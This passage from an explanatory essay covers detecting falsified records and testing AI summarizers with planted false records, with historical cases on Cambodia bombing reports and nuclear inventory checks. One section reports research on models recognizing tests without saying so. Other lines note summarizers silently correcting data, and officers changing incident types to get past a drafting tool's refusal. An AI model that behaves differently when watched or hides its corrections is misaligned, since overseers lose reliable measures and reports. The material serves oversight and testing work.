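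The final law meets part of the rule on visible corrections. A defense lawyer who has both the first draft and the signed report can find each original value and its replacement by comparing them. The law does not require either document to give a reason for a change. If a supervisor also edited the report, the audit trail does not have to show who changed "no threats" to "threats."

Axon has since added an option to keep first drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says the option is off by default so that the system does not store drafts before a department has updated its policies. The system still does not keep edited versions. A department can also set it to delete a draft along with the footage behind it. In California, this would break the law if the department kept the report longer than the footage. The guide advises against this setting for departments that keep reports longer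 than footage.

Before the first draft, officers can type or dictate extra details for the model to include, but the audit trail records only that they added something, and the system does not store what it was. If an officer types "he threatened her," the sentence may appear in a document labeled as AI-generated. An investigator could compare the draft with the recording and see that the recording does not support the claim, but could not tell whether it came from the officer or the model. California's law makes this worse by providing that a draft is not the officer's statement.

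The company may have a stake in the wording too. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that firms selling these tools also sell other police technology, and may prefer reports that omit that technology or show it in a good light. Stanley describes this as an incentive and does not report a known case. Outsiders could look for such a pattern by comparing many retained drafts with the recordings.

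Axon offers optional safeguards against careless review. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy ring consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 percent. Both check that the officer edited the draft, but an officer can do the required editing and still miss a false statement that someone made threats. The word count is the worse measure because moving words counts as changing them. In a 400-word draft with a 10 percent minimum, an officer could reach the required 40 words by moving a paragraph, while correcting "threats" to "no threats" would count as only one.

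The audit trail records the incident type the officer enters each time, a feature other agencies could copy. It can reveal that the system refused to draft a report on one type of incident and that the officer then chose another type to get around the block.

### Finding corrections that nobody declared

A model can leave corrections out of its change record. The regulator can use ordinary software to find them by comparing the values in the summary with those in the records behind it.

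The software first takes dates, amounts, names and counts from the fixed fields of each report and puts them in a common format, so that "8 July" and "07/08" do not look like a disagreement. It does the same for the summary, matches the two sets by report number, and removes every difference that the change record explains. For the chemical plant, the result might be:

| Item | In the records | In the summary | In the change record? |
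|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 200 | 200 | No change |
| Date of the last valve test | 28 June | 8 July | No |
| Valve tests after the deadline | 0 | 1 | No |
| Reports of a leak | 1 | 0 | No |

Recalculating the totals helps because a short summary may mention "one late test" without giving its date. The records contain no late tests, so the model must have changed a value or invented one.

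This comparison cannot cover the many reports that a one-page summary never mentions. To include them, the regulator can have the model fill in a table with a row for every report before it writes the summary. The software then checks all 200 rows against the records, and a second comparison shows which rows the summary left out or changed.

Running the summarizer again on the same records helps to explain a difference. The regulator should use the same model, instructions and settings, and compare the new summaries with the one that arrived. If most of them also give 8 July, the model habitually corrects the date. If they all give 28 June, either the first summary was an unusual run or somebody edited it afterwards. Suppose the model makes this correction one time in five. The chance that it would not do so in any of 20 new runs is

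0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01,

so 20 runs with the date unchanged would be a good reason to ask who had access to the summary. EFF noted that nobody could do a comparison like this with Draft One, because the system kept no earlier versions to show whether the model interpreted the same recording differently each time.

Agreement between runs does not show that a summary is faithful, because a model that always corrects Sunday dates will make the same change in every run. Comparing the summary with the records would still reveal the change. Neither method detects a forged date that the model has copied correctly.

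The regulator should investigate each unexplained difference until it finds the cause, such as a formatting error, a misreading, a silent correction by the model or a later edit by a person. If the cause is a silent correction, the regulator should also recheck the record, because the correction may reflect a real problem with it.

### When there are too many flags

The obvious objection is that a regulator who sees every correction will soon stop reading them. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a year and the model questions 3 percent of them. That makes 300 flags, and at five minutes each they would take

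300 × 5 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours.

An office can spare 25 hours a year, but 300 flags are too many for a one-page summary. The office should therefore record every correction and show only selected ones in the summary.

A threshold is the simplest way to select them. One based on consequences works better than one based on size, because moving a date by a day matters if it crosses a deadline, while moving another by a month may not. Under that threshold, the summary would flag report 137, since its two possible dates fall on either side of 30 June. A threshold can still miss gradual change. Antarctic ozone fell for several years before it first dropped below NASA's limit of 180 DU in 1983. A forger who knows the threshold can also stay within it.

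Grouping similar flags saves space and can reveal a pattern. "Twelve reports have dates on which the plant was closed, and the same account last edited eleven of them" is more alarming than twelve separate notes. But a group can hide a serious case among trivial ones. If the model puts report 137 under "40 weekend dates, probably typing errors," the regulator may never open it. Sorting the reports in each group by possible consequences, with missed deadlines first, reduces this risk.

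A separate exception report can list every flag and keep the summary readable, but people may not open it. The clinical trial guideline addresses a similar problem by making audit trail review a planned activity whose depth depends on the risk, according to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*. A regulator could likewise assign someone to read the exception report by a set date and check a random sample of the flags that fell below the threshold.

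These methods work best together, with Farman's monthly count added to the summary: "The model flagged 31 of the 200 reports, compared with 6 last year. One of them, report 137, affects a deadline. The exception report lists the others." A regulator who reads only the summary would still see the jump from 6 to 31. The NASA team first noticed the ozone hole in the same way, through a sudden rise in flags.

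## Testing the summarization stage with planted false records

When the number of flags jumps from 6 to 31, the regulator knows that something has changed, but can't tell from any count of flags how many false records the model missed. To measure that, a tester has to write false records and plant them among the genuine reports.

Airports test their baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that projects X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and records how many the screener spots. Screeners at the airport in the study spotted 88 percent of the projected weapons. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Software engineers in the 1970s used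 a similar method, adding known bugs to a program and counting how many the testers found.

### Planning the test

The tester first chooses which kinds of falsification matter. At the chemical plant, these are the ones that would hide a missed deadline, a leak or a skipped test. Each kind needs its own planted records, because a summarizer can be good at catching one kind and bad at catching another.

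Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A regulator who planted only altered dates and figures would not learn whether the summarizer overlooks missing tests.

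A planted record also has to contain a clue, like the Sunday date in report 137. Without one, no summarizer could catch the forgery from the text, so a failure would not be evidence about the model. But clues can be too obvious. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models caught them so easily. Past cases of falsification, with names and details changed, are a good source of realistic material.

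Before the test starts, the tester lists every planted record, the original it replaces and the clue it contains, then gives a hash of the list to someone outside the agency. The tester then can't quietly drop embarrassing failures from the list. The hash also protects against a forger who gets caught and claims the false record was part of a test. The list has to stay off any system the summarizer can search.

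The planted records should go into the feed that the summarizer reads, never into the archive. A false report in the archive could mislead someone years later, and with a tamper-evident log, the tester could not remove it without leaving a trace. But if the software compares each report with its logged hash, it will reject every planted record because none will have a matching hash. The tester therefore has to test the hash check separately and switch it off for the planted records when testing the model.

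The people who run the summarizer can be told that tests happen, as airport screeners are, but not when or with which records. Someone who holds the list of planted records must see each affected summary before it reaches anyone who might act on it, and replace it with one made from the genuine reports. That person must also delete any intermediate summaries, search indexes and stored copies that contain the planted text. Some records are too risky to plant, such as a report of a gas leak that could send out an emergency crew, or a false accusation against a real person.

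The tester then scores each planted record as a pass-through, silent correction, omission or flag. A flag counts only if it identifies the planted fault, so a note about a spelling mistake in report 137 would not count. Software can do much of the scoring, but a person should check a sample. Litvak used a model to match the systems' comments to the planted errors, and found that its first methods were too crude.

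### What 40 planted records can show

Suppose an office that receives 10,000 reports a year plants 40 false ones over the year, ten of each of four kinds. Its model fills in a table row for every report before writing the summary, and omits none of the planted details. The results are:

| Planted falsification | Flagged | Passed through | Silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date on which the plant was closed | 7 | 0 | 3 |
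| A total that disagrees with the figures behind it | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pressure readings copied from an earlier report | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| "All valves tested," with one valve missing from the list | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **All four kinds** | **30** | **6** | **4** |

The flag rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75 percent. With only 40 trials, chance could easily have moved this figure, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent. For the missing valves alone, the rate is 5 out of 10 and the interval runs from 24 to 76 percent. Ten records of a kind are enough to reveal a possible weak spot but not to measure it. The interval also assumes that the trials are independent, so the office would learn much less from 40 copies of the same trick in one batch than from 40 different records spread over the year.

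The flag rate can help to estimate how many real falsifications the reports contain. Suppose that the model also flags 15 genuine reports that investigators later confirm as false. If it catches real falsifications as often as planted ones, the estimated total is

15 ÷ 0.75 = 20,

so it missed about five. Using the two ends of the interval for the flag rate gives a total of between 17 and 25.

The estimate depends on planted and real falsifications being equally easy to catch, which the test cannot establish. Forgers try to hide what they have done, and may think of tricks that the tester did not. If the model flags only 30 percent of real falsifications, the same 15 flags imply a total of

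15 ÷ 0.30 = 50,

and it missed 35. The results for the planted records would look exactly the same in both cases. Real forgeries could also be easier to catch than planted ones if the forgers are careless, but a regulator would be wise not to count on that.

Litvak did not know how well the planted errors matched those that occur naturally in papers, and considered using the catch rate for each type of error to estimate how common it is. Litvak points out that this method fails for types that no system can catch. The Menu reports were one such type, because the routine files held no clue to the real targets. An archive could contain thousands of such reports without changing the estimate of 20.

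*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives figures for the same calculation on real documents. It used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker caught 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. In a random sample of 60 papers, it raised 316 possible mistakes, of which people confirmed 263. If the natural mistakes were as easy to catch as the planted ones, the 60 papers contained about 263 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 438 mistakes. The checker caught 67 percent of planted mistakes in mathematics but only 54 percent of those in cross-references, so the right divisor also depends on how common each kind of mistake is.

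A perfect score can mislead as well. Suppose that the model flags all of 60 planted records. A model that misses one in 20 would still do this with a probability of

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the result is compatible with a miss rate of about 5 percent. Bringing that limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 planted records without a miss.

### Controls and false alarms

A model that flagged every report would catch every planted record, so the tester also needs controls, genuine reports that someone has confirmed to be true. The tester should copy and save some of these the same way as the planted records, but without changing their contents. If the model flags these copies more often than the untouched controls, it is probably reacting to traces of the tester's handling, such as an odd file format.

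Suppose the model flags 6 of 200 controls, or 3 percent. If 20 of the year's 10,000 genuine reports are false, the expected numbers are:

- real falsifications flagged: 20 × 0.75 = 15
- true reports flagged: 9,980 × 0.03 ≈ 299

Only 15 of the 314 flags, or about 5 percent, would be right. The model is fairly accurate on each report, but true reports are so much more common than false ones that even a low error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.3 percent would leave about 30 false alarms, and a third of the flags would be right.

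The checker in *To Err Is Human* did much better, with 83 percent of its alarms correct. The papers in its sample had more than four confirmed mistakes each, so an office where one report in 500 is false should not expect a similar share of correct alarms from the same software.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether its other comments described real problems in the original text. Systems that made more comments generally caught more planted errors. Pooling comments from different models considerably raised the number of errors caught, which suggests that an agency could use a second model to catch what the first one misses. But pooling would also combine the models' false alarms, so the agency should run its controls through both models before deciding whether to add the second.

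### Testing the people who check

Agencies often rely on a person to check what the model writes, but it is hard to tell from ordinary work how well that person checks. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a reviewer who changes little may have received an accurate draft or may not have looked closely. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they sent. Those edits show that clinicians were reading the drafts, but not what share of the errors they caught.

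Experiments with planted errors can measure what share of errors people catch. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, which concerns AI-assisted student writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54 percent of 12 planted errors. The errors included invented citations and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The best of the four groups caught 61 percent.

How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of company emissions, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of figures that matched the table but broke the rules for what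 to count. The forged date in report 137 resembles this last type, because a reviewer has to think of checking whether the plant was open.

Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. People with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Participants who had to supply the correct value for each error they flagged ended up flagging fewer errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms. An agency that wants its reviewers to report problems should therefore not require them to work out the correct value first.

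Experts also make mistakes when the AI does. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some in the second group may never have seen the errors.

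A warning about the specific case may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a colored rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The 95 percent interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

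Human review can still be valuable. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also warns that human reviewers, like automated checkers, may find omissions particularly hard to spot. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified an average of only 70 percent of what the AI drafted, and those who trusted it more tended to verify less.

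The tester can measure reviewers separately from the model by changing a detail in some finished summaries before the reviewers see them. If the model misses a quarter of false records and reviewers catch half of those, then

0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5 percent

get past both. This assumes that the model's misses are no harder for people than other errors. They may well be harder, so the tester should also send reviewers some of the summaries in which the model repeated a planted falsehood.

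Tests can also improve reviewers' performance. People tend to miss rare targets more often, partly because they stop looking sooner or pay less attention to the targets' features. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters, then added trials that always contained one of the targets and told the students where it was. In an experiment that planted both letters, the students' success on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. In another, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted trials.

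Reading a report is very different from finding a letter, and a quarter of the trials in those two experiments were planted, far more than an agency could use. The result is still a reason to vary what the tester plants, because reviewers who see only false dates may get better at finding those without getting better at finding missing tests.

### When models and people recognize the test

A model that suspects a test may check the records more carefully than usual, which would inflate its flag rate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5 percent of tests and the later Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.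 A tester who searched the model's output for words like "test" would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

A model's internal activity can differ between test prompts and ordinary ones even when its output doesn't mention the difference. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate the two kinds of prompt. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models may not have used this information, but the tester cannot assume that they ignored it.

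Planting a few false records among thousands of real ones gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial exam does, because the instructions, the software and nearly all the reports are the usual ones. The tester can also vary the number of planted records in a batch. If the model flags 75 percent of them when a batch contains ten but only 50 percent when it contains one, the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary work, provided that both figures come from enough trials.

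People learn to recognize tests too. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the false threat images and, after adjusting for how they had chosen the images, estimated that 34 percent looked unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was in a place no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such problems appeared in 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent of images of bags. Screeners who learn to look for these oddities could score well and still miss a real weapon.

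The equivalent in an office might be a planted report that always arrives on a Monday or always carries the name of an inspector nobody has met. Different people should take turns writing the planted records, and the tester should use each one only once. Operators also need an incentive to treat every flag as real. If they start to dismiss odd records as "probably another test," the exercise has made the office less safe. Airports address this by telling screeners that the threat was false immediately after a correct response. An office could do the same as soon as the operator reports the flag.

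### Live tests and benchmarks

An offline benchmark, a fixed set of test material that researchers run outside any working system, avoids some of these problems. Nobody can act on a false record in it, and every model gets the same questions. Running 300 trials is also affordable, since the best model in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents per paper. Planting 300 records in a live system would take a lot of work to clean up.

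A benchmark usually leaves out the rest of the reporting chain, so it would not show that transcription software had corrected the suspect date in a scanned report before it reached the summarizer, or that reviewers skip the exception report on busy days. Public benchmarks also become less useful once developers can train on them. Litvak published the papers and errors anyway, arguing that others could easily repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

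An agency can get some of the benefits of both by running its own software and instructions on a private copy of its archive. It could use a public benchmark to narrow the choice of models, test the best ones on the copy with several hundred planted records, and then plant a few dozen in the live system to see whether the results hold there.

Both kinds of result apply only to the model and instructions that were tested, and either can change without anyone at the agency knowing. Litvak recorded the date of every run for this reason. The agency should repeat a small test on a schedule and after every change it knows about. If the flag rate is still 75 percent, the model will flag 11 or fewer of 20 new planted records only about 4 percent of the time. A score that low would justify no longer relying on the old figure and running the full test again.

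## Checking records against independent evidence

A summarizer that flags every planted record can still pass on a real forgery that contains no clue that it is false. The evidence that could expose such a forgery lies outside the records, so neither a better model nor closer study of the summary would help.

Information theory makes this precise. Let F stand for whether someone falsified the records, R for the records and S for the summary. The *mutual information* I(F; R) measures how much, on average, reading the records reduces uncertainty about F. If honest and false records are equally likely at the start and reading them settles the question, they carry one bit of information about it. According to the *data-processing inequality*,

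I(F; S) ≤ I(F; R).

In words, processing the records can lose information about whether they are false but cannot add any.

Suppose the chemical plant must keep the pressure in a tank below 9.0 bar, and takes four readings a day.

| Records | Readings (bar) | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.1, 9.4, 8.0, 8.5 | 33.0 | 8.25 |
| False | 8.2, 8.3, 8.2, 8.3 | 33.0 | 8.25 |

The false readings hide a breach of the limit. A summary that gives only the total or the average is the same for the true and false readings, so it can't show which set the plant filed. The individual readings give some evidence, because the false ones are suspiciously even.

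The inequality limits what a summary can contain, but a busy reader may still learn more from a good summary than from the files. For example, "All four readings were within 0.1 bar of one another" is more useful to a regulator than an unopened spreadsheet. The inequality also applies only when the records are the summarizer's sole source of information about the event. A model trained on William Beecher's 1969 newspaper article on the bombing of Cambodia would have a second source, but an overseer could not check it unless the model cited it.

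The Air Force's routine files on the bombing carried almost no information about whether they were false, so no summary of them could carry more. An overseer in that position needs independent evidence, E. The gain from it is the last term in

I(F; R, E) = I(F; R) + I(F; E | R),

which is what E adds for someone who has already read the records. A photocopy of report 137 adds nothing. A gate log showing that nobody entered the plant on 28 June adds a great deal.

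### How many records to check

Independent evidence usually costs time and money, so an overseer can check only a sample. Let f be the share of records that are false, and p the chance that a check exposes a false record when it meets one. A single random check then succeeds with probability fp and fails with probability 1 − fp. All n checks fail with probability (1 − fp)ⁿ, so the chance of exposing at least one false record is

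1 − (1 − fp)ⁿ.

About one in five of the B-52 sorties listed for South Vietnam during the secret raids had really hit Cambodia. At that rate, 14 perfect checks give

1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 95.6 percent.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that a check exposes a false record | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 14 |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 299 |
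| 1 in 100 | 50% | 598 |
| 1 in 500 | 100% | 1,497 |

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ fp. The size of a large archive hardly matters, so 14 checks would be enough for 20,000 sorties or for two million. In a small archive, the formula overestimates the number needed. With one forgery among the plant's 200 reports, it gives 598 checks, but checking 190 reports is enough for a 95 percent chance of including the forgery.

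The formula also shows that a large sample cannot make up for a check that is unable to detect falsification. Comparing thousands of strike reports with the Air Force's statistical tables would have exposed nothing, because the tables came from the reports. In that case p is zero, so the chance of detection is zero for any n.

The regulator has to pick the sample at random, after the records are complete. If the plant picks the reports, or knows in advance which ones the regulator will check, it can make sure those are true. If a check always catches a false record, fourteen checks without a mismatch are good evidence that fewer than one record in five is false. But if one record in 100 were false, fourteen checks would still find no mismatch about 87 percent of the time.

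### Which checks would have exposed the Cambodia reports

Nobody outside the secret made such checks at the time, so what follows is inference from how the operation worked.

| Check | Likely result | Would it have exposed the false location? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare fuel and flying hours with the reported target | The figures fit | No |
| Compare the bombs reported with the bombs taken from stores | The figures match | No |
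| Photograph the reported target from high altitude | Jungle hides much of the damage | Seldom |
| Visit the reported target | No new craters, unless other bombers hit it | Sometimes |
| Ask the pilot or navigator | The real target, if they answer truthfully | Yes |
| Visit the real target | Fresh craters in Cambodia | Yes, but only someone who already suspected it would go there |

Fuel use was a poor check on the reported targets because the bombers flew so far. A round trip from Guam is more than 8,000 kilometers. If the real and cover targets were 10 kilometers apart, the bombers flew at most 20 kilometers farther than the report implied, or about 0.25 percent of the trip. Ordinary differences in wind would have hidden the extra fuel use.

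Fuel records might have been more useful for exposing a later deception. Time reported that George Moses, a former Air Force captain, told the Senate in 1973 that he had been ordered to falsify reports of fighter-bomber strikes in Cambodia after the 1970 invasion. Moses said some strikes were as much as 100 miles inside the country, although General Earle Wheeler had said the limit was 30. If a report placed such a strike at the 30-mile line, the aircraft could have flown up to 140 miles farther, round trip, than the report implied, which is a large share of a short flight.

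Photographs carried the risk of a leak, and Nalty writes that even high-resolution film from U-2 spy planes did not show bomb damage under jungle well. Low-flying observation crews supplied an estimated 70 percent of the damage assessment for the secret raids, including sightings of collapsed bunkers and moving troops. But these crews flew over the real targets and reported to people who knew the secret. A similar flight over the cover targets, by a crew with no part in the operation, would have been an independent check.

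A visit to a cover target would have revealed the most if no bomber had been there. Planners sometimes prevented this, knowingly or not, by sending some bombers to the cover targets. Under Wheeler's plan of November 1969, 41 B-52s would go to Cambodia while others bombed the cover targets. Counting craters might still have exposed the false reports. The secret raids dropped an average of about 26 tons of bombs per aircraft. If six bombers hit a cover target and routine reports listed all 47 there, an investigator would have found the effects of about 156 tons, roughly an eighth of the reported 1,200-plus tons. Older craters and thick jungle would have made the count rough, but a gap that large could have been detected without an exact count.

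If real strikes on the cover targets would have satisfied inspectors in half the cases, p is 0.5 and the Senate would have needed 29 site visits in a war zone. Interviews would have been easier. Two members of each six-man B-52 crew knew for certain that they had crossed the border, so asking one random member of each crew gives p = 1/3 and requires 44 interviews. Asking only pilots and navigators reduces this to 14. Both figures assume that everyone who knew would have told the truth, but men under orders to keep the secret might well not have.

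### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Evidence from outside the reporting chain can be false too, if an adversary can tamper with it. From 1967 to 1972, an American operation called Igloo White tried to detect North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along it to pick up sounds, vibrations and the smell of urine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Other aircraft relayed the signals to two IBM computers in Thailand, which worked out where a convoy was heading, and jets could be overhead within five minutes. *The Closed World*, a history of computing in the Cold War, says that in most cases no American saw the target.

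The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors by playing tape recordings of truck engines, hanging up bags or buckets of urine and driving animals along the trail. The computers then plotted convoys that did not exist, and aircraft bombed empty jungle. The sensors were independent of the American pilots, but the people under surveillance could falsify the data.

The number of trucks destroyed came from the aircrews, who often had to judge the results at night. An Air Force study by CHECO, a program that documented the air war, found that crew reports were the only available measure of the results of certain sensor-guided strikes. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported that 2,586 strikes on moving trucks had destroyed 338 of them, about one for every eight strikes, and set off 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Air Force analysts thought these results were conservative.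 A crew's report was also a weak check on the sensors, because the crew went there expecting trucks.

The Air Force claimed many more trucks overall: 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The 338 trucks are less than 2 percent of the last figure, so decoys that fooled the sensors cannot explain most of any exaggeration. Gunships probably accounted for many of the claims, since Air & Space Forces Magazine calls them the most effective weapon against trucks and says they mostly found their own targets.

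The three totals add up to 36,000 trucks "destroyed or damaged." *The Closed World* gives an official claim of more than 35,000 destroyed. If both figures come from the same reports, the word "damaged" was dropped at some point. This matters because a truck can be damaged, repaired and damaged again, and so be counted several times.

In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Laos* (1971), Senate staff members James Lowenstein and Richard Moose wrote that the previous year's claimed total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Most officials, including Air Force officers, did not take the figures seriously and generally discounted them by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent. For 1970–71, the first discount leaves 14,000 trucks and the second leaves 5,000. Air & Space Forces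 Magazine calls the larger discount arbitrary, and neither discount could show which claims were false.

The embassy's count leaves out imports, so it is not decisive evidence. A country that starts the year with 10,000 trucks and imports 15,000 can lose 20,000 and still have 5,000 at the end. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Mark accepted that the match did not prove the claims, but thought it made them a reasonable starting point for discussion.

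Wrecks would have been better evidence. Daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found them, and the official explanation was that the enemy had dragged them into the jungle overnight. That was possible, but accepting it meant that a missing wreck could never count against a claim. According to a government *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* (1971), the embassy, which ran most of the war in Laos, apparently had no system for regularly reviewing photographs of individual strikes. Photographing a random sample of strike sites at first light would have left the enemy less time to remove wrecks and helped analysts measure how much to discount the claims, rather than guess.

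In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after coming all the way down the trail undetected. This was strong evidence that the sensors had missed important traffic, but weaker evidence about how many trucks had been destroyed, because a large enough shipment could lose most of its vehicles and still supply an offensive.

### How nuclear inspectors check declarations

Inspectors at nuclear plants do the same calculation that the truck counters needed, with measurements at each step. The plant's operator calculates the book inventory by adding the material received during a period to the opening stock and subtracting what has left. The difference between the book inventory and the measured closing stock is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF.

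An operator who has stolen material can hide the loss by lying about the closing stock. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes how an inspector can guard against this by remeasuring a sample of items and comparing the results with the operator's figures. The overall difference, scaled up to the whole stock, is called D.

In an invented example, a store opens the year with 190 kilograms, receives 60 and ships 50, so the books show 200. The operator declares 100 cans of 2.00 kilograms each:

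MUF = 200 − 200 = 0.

The books balance perfectly. The inspector then weighs ten cans chosen at random, and one declared at 2.00 kilograms weighs 1.80:

2.00 − 1.80 = 0.20 kilograms.

If errors in the two measurements normally produce a difference of about 0.02 kilograms, a difference of 0.20 kilograms is ten times the usual size. Inspectors commonly set the alarm threshold at two or three times the usual size. If four of the ten cans are each short by 0.20 kilograms, the average shortfall is 0.08 kilograms per can, so the estimated loss from all 100 cans is 8 kilograms.

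That estimate is rough. If 40 of the 100 cans are short, a sample of ten might easily include two or six of them instead of four, and the estimate would be 4 or 12 kilograms. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* explains that falsified data make the statistic more variable for this reason, and that its distribution can differ so much from the usual bell curve that an inspection plan becomes harder to evaluate.

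The thief's method also affects the chance of detection.

| Method | Total loss | What a sample of ten cans shows |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.20 kg from each of 40 cans | 8 kg | At least one short can, 99.6% of the time |
| Empty four cans | 8 kg | At least one empty can, 35% of the time |
| Take 0.02 kg from every can | 2 kg | No can stands out, but the average shortfall is about three times its usual error |

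Inspectors check both the individual items and the overall difference. A badly calibrated scale could produce an overall difference without any theft, because it would make the same small error on every can. Weighing a can of known mass would show whether the scale is wrong.

According to *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation* (2014), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, also tests the difference between what a shipper says it sent and what the receiver says arrived. Other regulators could copy both checks. The chemical plant's regulator could retest ten valves and compare the results with those the plant declared, or compare the plant's record of replacement parts with the supplier's invoices. If the plant and the supplier agreed to lie, only the retests would help.

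### Statistical signs of invented data

Where remeasuring is impossible, the numbers may still contain signs that somebody made them up. The usual tests look at digits, duplicates and variation.

In many collections of figures that range from tens to millions, such as invoices, the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent. Under this pattern, called *Benford's law*, the share of figures starting with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). People who invent invoices often spread the first digits too evenly, so comparing the digits with Benford's law can help reveal falsified records. This test is useless for figures confined to a narrow range, such as pressures that always fall between 7 and 10 bar.

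Last digits suit such readings better. If a gauge is precise enough, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often, so 200 readings should have about 20 of each. A person inventing numbers may avoid round ones. Suppose that 0 and 5 each appear eight times, 3 and 7 each appear 32 times, and the rest appear 20 times each. The standard test adds up the squared differences from 20, each divided by 20:

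4 × (12² ÷ 20) = 28.8.

Digits from honest records would give a result this high less than once in 1,000 tests. But a regulator who tested 5,000 honest inspectors would still expect up to five such results, or about 250 false alarms at the common threshold of one in 20. An inspector who rounds to the nearest half would also fail, because far too many of the digits would be zeros and fives.

Duplicates need the same care. Suppose each report has eight readings and each reading has ten equally likely values. The probability that two genuine reports match completely is 1 in 100 million. The plant's 200 reports form 19,900 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 0.0002, and one match would be very suspicious. With three readings per report, the probability for each pair is 1 in 1,000, and about 20 pairs of genuine reports would match. Real readings cluster around common values, which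 makes matches between genuine reports even more likely.

The third sign is too little variation. The genuine pressure readings at the start of this section have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.96 bar, while the false ones have 0.06 bar. A forger often keeps every number close to what seems normal, but a stuck gauge or a new control valve that works well also produces readings with little variation.

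Averaging removes all of these signs because it replaces the original digits, hides duplicates and shrinks the spread. The average of 25 independent readings varies only a fifth as much as a single reading, so a table of honest averages can look as smooth as a set of invented readings. An agency should run the tests on the source records before the model summarizes them, then include any suspicious result in the summary, such as "reports 41 and 88 share all eight readings."

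A forger who knows the tests can defeat them by using software to generate numbers with realistic digits and spread. Copying genuine data from elsewhere also works. The false coordinates in the Cambodia reports belonged to real proposed targets in South Vietnam, so their digits would probably have looked normal.

### When the evidence disagrees

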